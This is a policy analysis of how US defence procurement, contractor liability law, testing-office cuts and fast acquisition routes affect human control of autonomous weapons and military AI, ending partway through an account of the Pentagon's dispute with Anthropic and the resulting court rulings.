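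Suppose a programme office buys a targeting aid and later learns that operators do better when they see the camera image first. If the company owns the screen, only the company can make the change. It can charge a high price, delay the work or refuse. By then the military has trained its staff on the system and connected other equipment to it, so its threat to switch suppliers is weak. Miller and Clift describe the same loss of bargaining power as programmes mature.

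The problem is well documented for spare parts. Maintainers of the F/A-18 fighter tried for years to get the data rights for some cables from the prime contractor, but failed. They told auditors that they had to take the cables from grounded aircraft, according to Military Times' *Navy cannibalizing materiel for spare parts, watchdog says* (2025). None of the five programmes in a GAO review fully met the department's policy on intellectual property, MeriTalk reported. GAO (2025) also found that the department's guidance focuses on early-stage programmes, which does little for weapons already in service. These findings concern maintenance, so applying them to operators' screens is an inference, though rights to software give a contractor at least as much power as rights to a cable.

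Maven is the most important current example. According to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), the government paid for its development, but Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the US military and its allies. If the Minab investigators want the age of every image to stay on the screen, the department presumably needs Palantir to make the change. Palantir might do so within days, since a public disaster gives it a strong reason to cooperate. The department would have much less leverage if it wanted a modest improvement recommended by a psychologist.

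Toh and Mullins report that the military was also still struggling to remove one component, Anthropic's Claude model, from important systems after the two sides fell out. An office would face the same difficulty if it wanted to switch to a model whose advice operators could check more easily.

The Air Force has partly addressed this problem for its robotic wingmen by owning a set of common interfaces, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, that lets software from different companies run on different aircraft. Suppliers have more reason to listen to the Air Force when they know it can replace them. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) describes an April 2026 flight in which a Northrop Grumman test aircraft switched among three companies' autonomy software.

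However, common interfaces don't guarantee human control. Gerald Mako notes in the piece that the government is still limited in how thoroughly it can review companies' algorithms, because they are proprietary. Swapping software also creates a new risk for the operator, because two programs may respond slightly differently to the same command. A pilot in combat should not have to remember which one is running. The Air Force could reduce this risk by specifying the operator's controls as strictly as the connection to the aircraft.

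Companies reasonably object to giving up their intellectual property rights, because a company that spends its own money on a good model doesn't want a rival to get it free. NDIA (2024), the defence industry association, told the Pentagon that its "take-all" approach to these rights puts off start-ups and commercial firms. But a programme office can move a recommendation on the screen without rights to the model, if it has the right to build or alter the screen and documents that explain how the screen exchanges data with the model. Both are cheapest to buy before the award, while companies are still competing for the contract.

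### Three kinds of supplier

The incentives also depend on how a supplier makes its money. The largest prime contractors run long programmes, employ experienced engineers and are used to building what a specification describes. They know how to deliver and document human control if the specification includes it, but otherwise have little commercial reason to offer it.

Venture-backed firms such as Anduril more often design a product before looking for a buyer, so they can put a good abort control into a drone without waiting for an official to ask for one. They also need to grow quickly to justify what investors have paid, and a striking demonstration helps them do so. An accident could hurt them badly because they have fewer other programmes to fall back on.

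The Pentagon is a small part of commercial AI companies' business, so it has less influence over the basic design of their models. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (2023), Bowne, a US military lawyer, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms. They found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting process, and preferred flexible, negotiated contracts to fixed requirements. Bowne recommends offering more flexible contracts. This would bring in more bidders, but the buyer would have to keep a few results fixed, such as the time an operator has to stop an attack.

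Defence contracting revenue is still concentrated in the older companies. In fiscal 2025 Lockheed Martin had $76 billion and RTX had $35 billion, while Anduril had $912 million and Palantir $903 million, according to Toh and Ayoub. But Anduril and Palantir are growing much faster. In a typical year between 2016 and 2025, Anduril's defence revenue rose by 143% and Palantir's by 54%.

Total revenue understates a company's importance in a particular market. The Army has combined 75 agreements with Palantir into one, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Some smaller firms that win contracts, such as Saildrone and Shield AI, rely on Palantir for key components. A buyer could therefore choose among several drones and still depend on one company's software. The revenue figures measure concentration, but they don't show that concentration has made operators' controls worse. It probably leaves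 a dissatisfied programme office with fewer alternative suppliers.

### When can an injured person sue the company?

The threat of a lawsuit gives most manufacturers a reason to make their products safer than the customer asked. But military suppliers have a special defence against such lawsuits, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), a case about a helicopter's escape hatch.

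In 1983 a Marine Corps helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach. Its copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but could not get out, and drowned. His father argued that the hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the water pressure, and other equipment blocked the handle. A jury awarded the father $725,000, but an appeals court reversed the verdict. The Supreme Court accepted, by five votes to four, that a contractor could have a defence, and sent the case back for the lower court to clarify whether this contractor had met the conditions for that defence.

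A military supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications
2. the equipment conformed to those specifications
3. the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not

The majority reasoned that choosing a weapon's design means weighing safety against combat effectiveness, and that juries should not second-guess the officials who choose. It also expected suppliers to raise their prices to cover lawsuits. The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform, a business lobby, repeats that argument in *Covering the Contractors* (2017).

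The government contractor defence gives a company no legal reason to exceed an approved specification. If officials approve a poor abort control in enough detail, the company gets the same protection as it would for an excellent one. It may face more risk if it adds something officials have not approved. If its engineers add software that turns the drone away from buses, and the software steers the drone into a group of soldiers, the company would probably have to defend that feature in court because officials never considered it. The law firm Wiley's *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors* summarises the principle: contractors are protected when they follow directions and exposed when they use their own discretion.

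A contractor can avoid this simply by showing officials the improvement and asking them to approve it. The Court said the defence could cover designs the contractor had developed, because it did not want to discourage contractors from taking part in design. The law therefore discourages unapproved improvements much more than improvements in general.

A more serious weakness of the duty to warn is that it covers only dangers the company knows about. The Court included the duty so that companies would not hide risks, but it gives them a reason not to look for them. A company that runs trials and finds that crews miss half the false targets has to tell the government or risk losing the defence, while a company that never runs the trials has nothing to report. Justice Brennan complained in dissent that the defence would cover even a blatant defect, "so long as the contractor missed it", and feared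 that approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp". The majority rejected a stricter test that would have done more for human control, by making a contractor with a real part in the design tell officials about safer alternatives it reasonably knew of.

The defence succeeded in a suit over a crash of the Osprey aircraft, which a court dismissed because the Navy had approved the specifications of the engine filter at issue, according to Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Upholds Dismissal of Marine Helicopter Crash Suit*. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a case about a contractor's negligence at a base in Afghanistan, six U.S. Supreme Court justices noted that the defence generally does not cover stock models or alleged defects that the specifications don't address. They were summarising the 1988 rule and did not change it for equipment. Even so, contractors are likely to reconsider their risks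 and prices after the ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026).

These limits could help human control. If a contract states only that the drone must destroy tanks, it does not specify how an operator calls the drone back. A company worried about lawsuits then has a reason to submit a detailed design for the abort control to officials. The looser requirements that the Pentagon now favours might make this more common, though this prediction is based on the legal rules and assumes that the company fears a lawsuit.

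That fear is strongest when American troops are hurt. They generally can't sue their own government for injuries in service, so the manufacturer is the obvious one to sue. Foreign civilians have much less chance of compensation. Toh and Ayoub note that victims of US military action usually depend on an ad hoc system of payments. *War Torts, Autonomous Weapon Systems, and Liability*, a law review article, proposes an engineering design standard and limited strict liability. Strict liability would make someone pay without proof of fault. If suppliers had to pay, they would have a reason to look for dangers instead of waiting to learn of them. They would also charge more, and the government would probably bear much of the cost.

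### What officials have to lose

Programme offices have their own reasons to leave human control out. An article in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) argues that the Pentagon's 35,000 contracting officers and 20,000 programme managers have "zero incentive" to risk breaking one of the thousands of procurement rules, and that they work apart from the troops who will use the equipment. It cites Special Operations Command as an exception because it mixes troops with technical staff. The article is an opinion piece in favour of faster buying and does not measure how officials behave.

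Cautious officials may help human control by insisting on another safety test, or hinder it by avoiding an unusual requirement for fear that a losing bidder will protest to GAO. A protest usually holds up the contract while GAO decides, which can take up to 100 days. Officials would find it difficult to defend choosing a bidder because they preferred the feel of its controls. They could much more easily defend rejecting one whose operators caught 60% of false targets when the invitation to bid required 85%. Officials who fear protests should therefore prefer a published threshold to a general mark for quality.

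Time pressure is harder to deal with. Research money normally has to be committed within two years, and if a programme falls behind, Congress or the service may spend the money elsewhere. A three-month trial with crews visibly delays the schedule by three months, while any harm from skipping it doesn't show until the system is in use.

Officials also change jobs, so they may see little of the benefit from better controls. Suppose Bidder B's controls would prevent an average of $20 million in losses, spread evenly over 12 years. The government would gain by paying an extra $10 million for them. But a manager who stays for three of those years would have to fund the whole $10 million and would see only $5 million of the benefit. The manager may see no benefit at all, because the drone may not reach the troops during that posting.

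Mistaken strikes that human control prevents are hard to document. Auto GCAS, which steers jets away from the ground, did not have this problem because a flight path shows when the system has saved a jet. Planting errors in a targeting aid's output could provide similar evidence. If crews catch 60% of the planted errors before a redesign and 90% afterwards, the manager can cite the improvement in a performance review.

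### Lobbying and what the industry asks for

Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million on lobbying in 2025 and RTX spent $10.6 million, both slightly less than five years earlier. Over the same period, Palantir's spending roughly doubled to $4.4 million and Anduril's roughly tripled to $1.7 million, according to Toh and Ayoub. Relative to defence revenue, Palantir spent about 30 times as much as Lockheed Martin, although some of its lobbying presumably concerned its civilian business. These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on, and they can't show how much of the lobbying concerned human control or what it achieved.

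Companies can also gain influence when their current or former staff take Army posts. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became under secretary of the Army in September 2025, and promised to give up his remaining shares and stay out of most matters affecting the company. The Army also commissioned executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab as reserve officers to advise on AI. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts with companies, but they could still affect what it thinks it needs before it awards any contract.

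The defence industry's submissions show some support for human control. In July 2024 NDIA, which represents more than 1,700 companies, asked the Pentagon to clarify which high-risk uses require a human in the loop. It called the lack of policy guidelines the greatest challenge to adopting AI and asked for clear "guardrails". It also wanted research into independent testing and ways for a system to shut down gracefully. It recommended keeping a person in charge of an AI-enabled weapon's final behaviour for the foreseeable future, and warned that AI might be "over-promising and under-delivering".

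Clear rules suit suppliers, because a company that pays for crew trials doesn't want to lose a contract to one that skips them. NDIA also favoured a voluntary approach based on risk, commercial contract terms and protection from having to disclose proprietary information, all of which would make a rule harder to enforce. It described the supplier as the developer and the government as the "deployer", and placed the human in the loop at the deployment stage. That division would leave the armed forces responsible for the operator, while the supplier decides much of what the operator can see and do.

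### Why some companies invest anyway

Users can make a system fail commercially by refusing to use it, as the designers of Auto GCAS feared pilots would. A company selling a targeting aid has a similar interest in winning operators' trust. The danger is that it could win that trust without improving human control. The West Point cadets believed a claim of extensive testing whether or not it was true, so a supplier could raise trust through better marketing alone.

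Accidents harm suppliers as well as users, and public accidents show both the consequences of poor testing. During a Navy exercise off California, drone boats from BlackSea Technologies that ran Anduril's software proved hard to coordinate, and the Navy paused operations for safety. The problem was in integrating the two companies' software, and Anduril said it later fixed the fault. After that exercise and crashes in Army and Air Force tests, Anduril acknowledged the importance of testing that finds problems in controlled settings, according to Toh and Ayoub.

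Good controls can also make a weapon easier to approve. Collins Aerospace's software for robotic wingmen lets an operator intervene and shows the reasons for its recommendations. Mako argues in the Lieber Institute piece that such features can reduce legal and operational difficulties. In a four-hour test flight in February 2026, an operator on the ground gave the aircraft high-level commands and kept supervisory control. This worked with one aircraft in a planned test, but a crew supervising several aircraft under attack would find it much harder.

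Building in human control may also help exports. Many governments review whether a new weapon can comply with the laws of war before they use it, and a supplier with logs and crew trials can answer their questions more easily. Palantir already licenses Maven to US allies. Export sales are a plausible commercial reason to invest in human control, but a foreign customer may care just as much about price and range.

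The clearest public effect has come from companies' need to recruit and keep engineers. Toh and Mullins recount that Google was the Pentagon's main industry partner on Project Maven until 2018, when thousands of its employees protested and the company withdrew. Palantir took over the contract, and the project continued. A company that competes for scarce engineers has to consider what they are willing to build, and credible human control may persuade some of them to stay.

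## Does faster buying weaken the checks on human control?

It takes time to find out how well crews can control a system, and both companies and programme offices want to move quickly. Since 2025 the Pentagon has given them more ways to do so. None of these faster routes cancels a rule on human control, and Directive 3000.09 covers an autonomous weapon however the government pays for it. But the faster routes skip or postpone many of the points at which an official would have asked whether an operator can stop the weapon.

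### What the fast routes leave out

| Route | How it saves time | What happens to checks on the operator's role |
|---|---|---|
| Other transaction agreement | The two sides negotiate their own terms, outside most procurement rules | Clauses on data, audits and testing apply only if officials write them in |
| Commercial solutions opening | Officials publish a problem and companies answer with short pitches | Bidders start without a detailed specification |
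| Middle tier of acquisition | The programme aims for a working prototype or completed fielding within five years | The law does not list it among the programmes that the Pentagon's test office must oversee |
| Software Acquisition Pathway | Users get a first working release within about a year, then regular updates | Users must take part, but nobody has to write an oversight plan |

Suppose the Army wants the tank-hunting drone quickly. It publishes the problem of how to stop tanks beyond the range of its guns, and companies reply with a few pages and a presentation. The Army picks one and signs an "other transaction" agreement for a prototype. If it held a competition for that agreement and the prototype succeeds, it can order thousands of drones from the same company without a second competition.

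Human control then depends on how the agreement defines success. If success means hitting eight tanks out of ten, the drone can go into production before anyone has tested the abort command. Officials negotiate the terms themselves, so they can easily prevent this by adding a requirement to test the command first. They also have less reason to fear a long protest from losing bidders if they choose the drone with better controls, because GAO generally considers only whether an agency was entitled to use such an agreement, not whether it chose the right company.

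A 2025 Senate bill proposed to go further by letting the department award "production transactions" that skip the prototype, according to *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (Toh and Gledhill, 2025). Soldiers might then not try a drone's controls until the Army had already bought it in bulk.

The software pathway is the most promising of the four for human control. Its rules call for a written agreement that commits future users to take part throughout development, and for users to judge at least once a year whether the software is worth its cost. This gives operators a regular chance to report problems they notice, such as being unable to tell how old an image is. But they can't report false targets they approved without noticing, so the annual review will miss automation bias unless someone plants errors and counts how many the operators catch.

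### The orders to go faster

In March 2025 Hegseth made the software pathway the preferred route for buying software, and told officials to use commercial solutions openings and other transaction agreements by default. An executive order in April extended the preference for commercial products and flexible agreements to defence buying generally. The reforms of November 2025 gave portfolio executives power over money and requirements, so fewer people have to agree before a design changes.

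Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 applies the same approach to AI. It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that slow fielding, along with data sharing, security approvals, contracting and hiring. It creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and tells the department to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The memorandum also states that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", and requires contracts that allow "any lawful use" of a supplier's AI.

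Most rules about operators are not statutes. The board's waiver authority, as worded, would cover the instruction on human systems integration and perhaps Directive 3000.09. The directive is somewhat better protected, because it has its own waiver procedure and Congress must be told of each waiver within 30 days. A decision to skip crew trials for a targeting aid would not require notice to Congress. The public doesn't know whether the board has waived any rules about operators.

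Testing with crews could fit within the 30-day target. Eleven soldiers could complete a few hundred runs in that time if the Army had the soldiers, the simulator and a set of planted errors ready before the model came out. Without that preparation, the first real test of how people use the new model will happen on the job. The memorandum also started Swarm Forge, a project that pairs combat units with technology companies to try new ways of fighting with AI. Swarm Forge could provide a test crew if somebody asked it to measure missed errors as well as speed.

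### Cuts to the test office

Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, in 1983 after scandals that included the failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink, arguing that it performed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". He expected to save $300 million a year, or 86% of the office's fiscal 2025 funding.

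The order cut authorised civilian posts from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* reported that the order also left 15 military posts and ended the work of outside contractors. Some of the posts have since been restored. The table comes from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

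| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first column adds up to 89 instead of 126, so the breakdown apparently leaves out some of the earlier posts. Even so, it shows that cyber assessment has regained nearly all its posts, while land warfare, which would probably handle a tank-hunting drone, has regained about a quarter.

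The office also cut the number of programmes it oversees from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The four warfare areas had about four programmes for each civilian post before the order, ten just after it and six by January 2026, if the list stayed at 173. Not every removal weakened oversight. Breaking Defense reported that some programmes had been cancelled or merged, and that the office had decided it no longer needed to watch others.

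Staff told GAO that they now covered more programmes, or unfamiliar kinds of warfare. The staff lost access to test data for about two months when the contractors' work stopped. They also worried that the services could use the middle tier to avoid some operational tests. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), even though Congress had provided $10.6 million in 2024 to increase that oversight.

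These warnings come from staff whose colleagues had just lost their jobs and who have an interest in a larger office. According to Military Times, GAO found a higher risk, not a confirmed case of a faulty weapon. But a smaller office will document fewer faults, so the lack of a confirmed case is weak reassurance.

### What Congress did about the cuts

Congress repeatedly objected to the order. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee asked Hegseth to explain it, noting an "increasing need" for independent operational testing (Bertuca 2025, *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers*). For fiscal 2026 Congress provided $336 million for operational testing, about $18 million more than the administration requested. The funding was accompanied by a statement of concern, which a story carried by ArcaMax described as a formal warning that was not legally binding.

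Congress also set a binding requirement in the fiscal 2026 defence authorization act: the secretary must request enough money each year for the test office to carry out its duties. In April 2026 the department requested $112.4 million for the office for fiscal 2027, two-thirds less than the year before. Either the department thinks a much smaller office can do everything the law requires, or it is testing how serious Congress is about the requirement. Senator Warren wrote in her letter that, as of May 2026, the department had provided neither a justification for the cuts nor the analysis of their effects that Congress had ordered.

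The House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed $127.4 million for the office in fiscal 2027, which is $15 million above the request and would restore about 7% of the proposed cut. Hegseth's order also led the office to eliminate its senior civilian deputy director posts. According to Senator Warren's letter, GAO found that such senior staff had put the testers on more equal terms with the military leaders of weapon programmes. Restoring the posts might help a tester who wants to delay a weapon more than a small increase in funds would.

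By the end of July 2026 the office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, including those that recorded Patriot's persistent training problems. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected. Copies of old editions survive elsewhere, but outsiders may have no public report to check for the same problems in a drone introduced in 2026.

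The department's fiscal 2027 request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group was almost 500 times its request for the test office. This ratio somewhat overstates the imbalance, because the services pay for most tests from their own budgets and the office mainly approves plans and judges results. Congress is also unlikely to provide most of the group's money. Even so, the department planned to vastly increase the number of autonomous systems to test while sharply cutting the number of people who would independently check the tests.

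### What happened with Replicator

The Pentagon had already tried to buy autonomous systems quickly. In August 2023 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field several thousand inexpensive autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, mainly to deter China. The initiative had roughly $1 billion over two years and mostly accelerated drones that the services or companies were already developing. That was a sensible way to save time, but it meant many decisions about the operator's controls predated Replicator.

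Replicator's deadline passed in August 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that the Pentagon had received hundreds of systems, not thousands. Some were unreliable, and others cost too much or took too long to make. Officials had also struggled to find software that could direct large numbers of drones from different companies. The department then moved the work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which ExecutiveGov said was to replace Replicator.

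Replicator's speed may have exposed the problem of coordinating different companies' drones sooner, rather than caused it. The slower programmes it drew on had not solved the problem either. The BlackSea drone boats that proved hard to coordinate off California, reportedly part of the same initiative, are consistent with this explanation. A fault that appears in an exercise does far less harm than one that appears in a war, provided the Navy has the authority and patience to pause, as it did.

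Much less is known about human control in the systems Replicator delivered. Hicks promised to keep to the department's responsible approach to AI and autonomy. No official appears to have said publicly whether any Replicator system went through the senior review, needed a waiver or fell outside the rules because an operator chose each target. The first publicly named weapon, AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, suggests that many fell outside the rules for that reason. Its operator watches a video feed and picks the target, and the company advertises a "wave-off" feature that lets the operator call off the attack late in the dive.

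The wave-off is a real form of human control in a weapon the Pentagon bought quickly. The company had developed it years earlier for its own product, so Replicator didn't produce it, but it shows that fast buying can bring in good controls that companies have already built. Nobody has published how often soldiers use it in time, or whether it works through jamming. Replicator's public target was a set number of systems by a set date. It had no equally public target for human control, so officials could have met their goal without learning whether anyone could call the drones back.

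### Who would own human control of drones?

The Pentagon has since changed how it manages its drone programmes. In mid-2026 Hegseth created a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In September he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a planned headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the services' separate drone efforts.

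A team called Project Agincourt is setting up the command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on the team's schedule:

- by 31 December 2026, talks with Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment and act somewhat like a military service
- by 7 January 2027, a nominee for commander
- by 1 October 2027, initial operations

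The team wrote that if Congress does not pass the legislation needed, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The new command could therefore start buying or directing purchases before lawmakers have decided what conditions to attach.

The approved mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by working with industry to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly, while "winning the cost exchange". Winning that exchange means making the enemy spend more to stop a drone than the drone costs. That goal gives the command a reason to resist expensive controls. If a second radio for abort commands adds $2,000 to a $10,000 drone, to use invented figures, a commander with $60,000 gets five drones instead of six. The mission statement doesn't mention operators or testing. Mission statements are short and leave out a great deal, but people cite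 them when two goals conflict.

Directive 3000.09 already makes the heads of the services and the Pentagon's research chief partly responsible for human control. The portfolio manager will presumably influence what goes into contracts, and the new command will influence how troops fight. Neither body's public description includes responsibility for ensuring that an operator can stop a drone in time. Patriot's training suffered for years under a similar split between those who bought the equipment and those who trained the crews.

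The new structure could end that division. If the command both trains crews and has a say in purchases, one officer could order a better screen and a longer course at the same time. But that officer could also drop both, and might prefer not to know how many false targets the crews miss. The command could reasonably write the human-control requirement and the portfolio manager put it into contracts, with the result measured by testers who answer to neither, though the Pentagon has been cutting that independent testing.

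A memorandum on defences against drones shows how officials are pressed to act quickly. On 5 November 2026 Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction", and to report it to the task force that coordinates those defences. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the revised text also dropped a line about coordinating a fielding review with a particular lawyer. The deletion may only be a correction of titles, because completed legal reviews still go to the department's general counsel.

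The reporting rule matters more. An official who asks for another week to check whether operators can tell a hostile drone from a friendly aircraft may now have to explain the delay, but nobody has to file a matching report on the risk of approving too early. Drones threaten American bases, and a commander who waits weeks for permission to shoot one down has a fair complaint. Officials could still report both risks on the same form with little extra work.

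### The case that scrutiny is weakening

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center and Julia Gledhill of the Stimson Center argue that lawmakers are removing the tools officials use to check suppliers' claims. Their most relevant example is the "alternative test and evaluation pathway", another provision of the 2025 Senate bill. It would replace fixed testing milestones with a more flexible process that depends heavily on companies testing their own products. It would also make engineers' developmental tests less distinct from operational tests with troops.

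The distinction between developmental and operational testing matters to human control. An engineer who built the abort function knows where it is and when to expect trouble, so the function can pass a developmental test even if a tired soldier would not find it in time. If officials merge the two kinds of test, they need to make sure that ordinary soldiers still take part without knowing what is coming. A merged test could meet that condition, but a company that pays for its own testing has little reason to insist on it.

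Toh and Gledhill also object to the broad definition of a "commercial" product, which now covers Palantir's licences for the Maven Smart System and Anduril's underwater drones. Procurement rules for commercial products have traditionally directed officials to rely on the supplier's existing quality checks instead of government inspection before delivery. That works for office chairs, because thousands of other customers would notice defects, but a targeting system has few civilian users, and none of them can report how it performs on targets.

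Their other main complaint is about prices. Companies used to have to certify their cost data on qualifying contracts above $2 million. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) explains that the final fiscal 2026 act raised the threshold to $10 million and exempted "nontraditional" contractors, a group that includes many technology firms. This has more to do with overcharging than with human control, but it does affect control indirectly. An official could tell from a detailed breakdown of labour costs whether a bidder had budgeted any hours for trials with crews, but not from a single licence price.

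Toh gives the example of a battlefield communications system that Anduril, Palantir and others were building for the Army under a fast programme. In a memo, the Army's chief technology officer called the system a "black box" and found that the Army could not control who had access to what. The Army later said it had mitigated the problems. Critics can cite the memo as proof that speed let a serious fault through, while supporters can answer that the Army caught it early and dealt with it quickly. Both are right, but the Army found the fault only because it had someone with enough expertise and access to look for it independently of the companies.

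### The case for short cycles

Supporters of faster buying can accept that testing is useful and still argue that slow buying has a poor record on human control, and that short cycles would let users correct a bad interface before it becomes permanent. The Patriot missile system had years of formal requirements, specialists and tests, but still gave crews an automatic mode that few of them could supervise. An office that updates its software every two months at least has six chances a year to fix problems found in testing.

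Slow buying can also delay safety features that people need. Auto GCAS reached F-16 squadrons sixteen years after its 1998 test flights, and a faster process might have saved some of the pilots who died in the meantime.

Traditional programmes do not reliably involve users either. In a separate review of Navy testing, GAO recommended that organisations representing the people who fight take part consistently in planning tests. The Navy did not agree. By contrast, a Pentagon official told reporters that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group was working with companies and "giving them live feedback" on the software that coordinates their drones. The official did not say whether the feedback covered human control or only performance, and a budget briefing is not neutral evidence. Still, a company that sees an operator struggle with a screen can change it within days, which Patriot's contractor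 could not have done.

Toh and Gledhill reply that there is little evidence that testing causes the long delays. They cite former acquisition leaders who blame the delays on too little testing during development, which lets problems surface late, when they are expensive to fix. GAO's own recommendations suggest that the two sides disagree less than they appear to. In December 2025 GAO urged the department to involve testers from the start, test repeatedly in short rounds and keep asking users for feedback. The department fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted five, but had carried out none of them by August 2026, according to Senator Warren's letter.

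Short cycles and independent testers therefore work well together. But the Pentagon has adopted short cycles while reducing the number of testers, and for each additional update someone must decide whether to repeat the trials with crews.

### What would settle the argument

An example with invented figures illustrates the main point of disagreement. Suppose a targeting aid makes 1,000 recommendations a month and 3% of them are false. Operators with a poor screen catch 60% of the false ones and miss 12 a month, while operators with a good screen catch 90% and miss three.

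| How the military buys the aid | False targets missed in the first 36 months of use |
|---|---|
| Slowly, with a good screen after thorough testing | 108 |
| Slowly, with a poor screen that stays for three years | 432 |
| Quickly, with a poor screen that the company fixes after three months | 135 |
| Quickly, with a poor screen that nobody measures | 432 |

Speed makes little difference to the total if someone finds the fault and gets it fixed, and none if nobody looks. The comparison leaves out that the slow version arrives years later and that the method it replaces makes mistakes too. But the 27 additional false targets in the third row could be people, and a later update can't undo a strike. Running the first three months as an exercise would prevent most of that harm while keeping most of the speed.

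To replace these invented figures with real ones, the Pentagon would need to run the same trial with planted errors on systems from fast and slow programmes, when troops first receive them and again a year later. It would also need to record how long a fix takes to arrive after an operator first reports a bad control. Supporters of the fast programmes would be right if those programmes scored lower at first but caught up within months, while Toh and Gledhill would be right if the gap remained.

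Comparing fast and slow programmes directly could still mislead, because officials tend to send simple or urgent purchases down the fast routes. The 2025 cuts offer a better test. The oversight list shrank by 92 programmes in one year, including some that the office dropped even though they were continuing. GAO could compare faults, near misses and crew performance in those programmes, before and after the change, with the same measures in similar programmes that stayed on the list. The office presumably dropped the programmes it considered safest, so comparing how much each group changed would be more informative than comparing their final results. Auditors with security clearances could do this without publishing anything about a particular weapon.

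## Can a supplier set limits on how its AI is used?

The AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 told officials to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused to allow its AI to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government then shut the company out of defence work, and Anthropic sued.

### From agreement to blacklist

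US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history, most of which neither side disputed. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

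Anthropic's usage policy, which lists what customers agree not to do with its models, was looser for the military than for the public. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited the two uses that led to the dispute.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed offering Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. The January memorandum then extended the demand to all suppliers. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that the memorandum required every Pentagon contract for AI services to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. The memorandum also directed the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may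 limit lawful military applications".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged draft contract terms with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, from December to March. On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The court noted that these threats conflicted, since the second would have treated the company as essential to national security.

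Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth followed with the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

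### Two courts disagree

The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement provision that Congress passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
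| Main ruling | 27 August: the designation was unlawful | 25 September: the designation was lawful, by two votes to one |

The 2010 provision defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had illegally punished it for publicly criticising the Pentagon. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. However, the evidence showed that the company had no access to models once the department had installed them. MeriTalk reported that Lin left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

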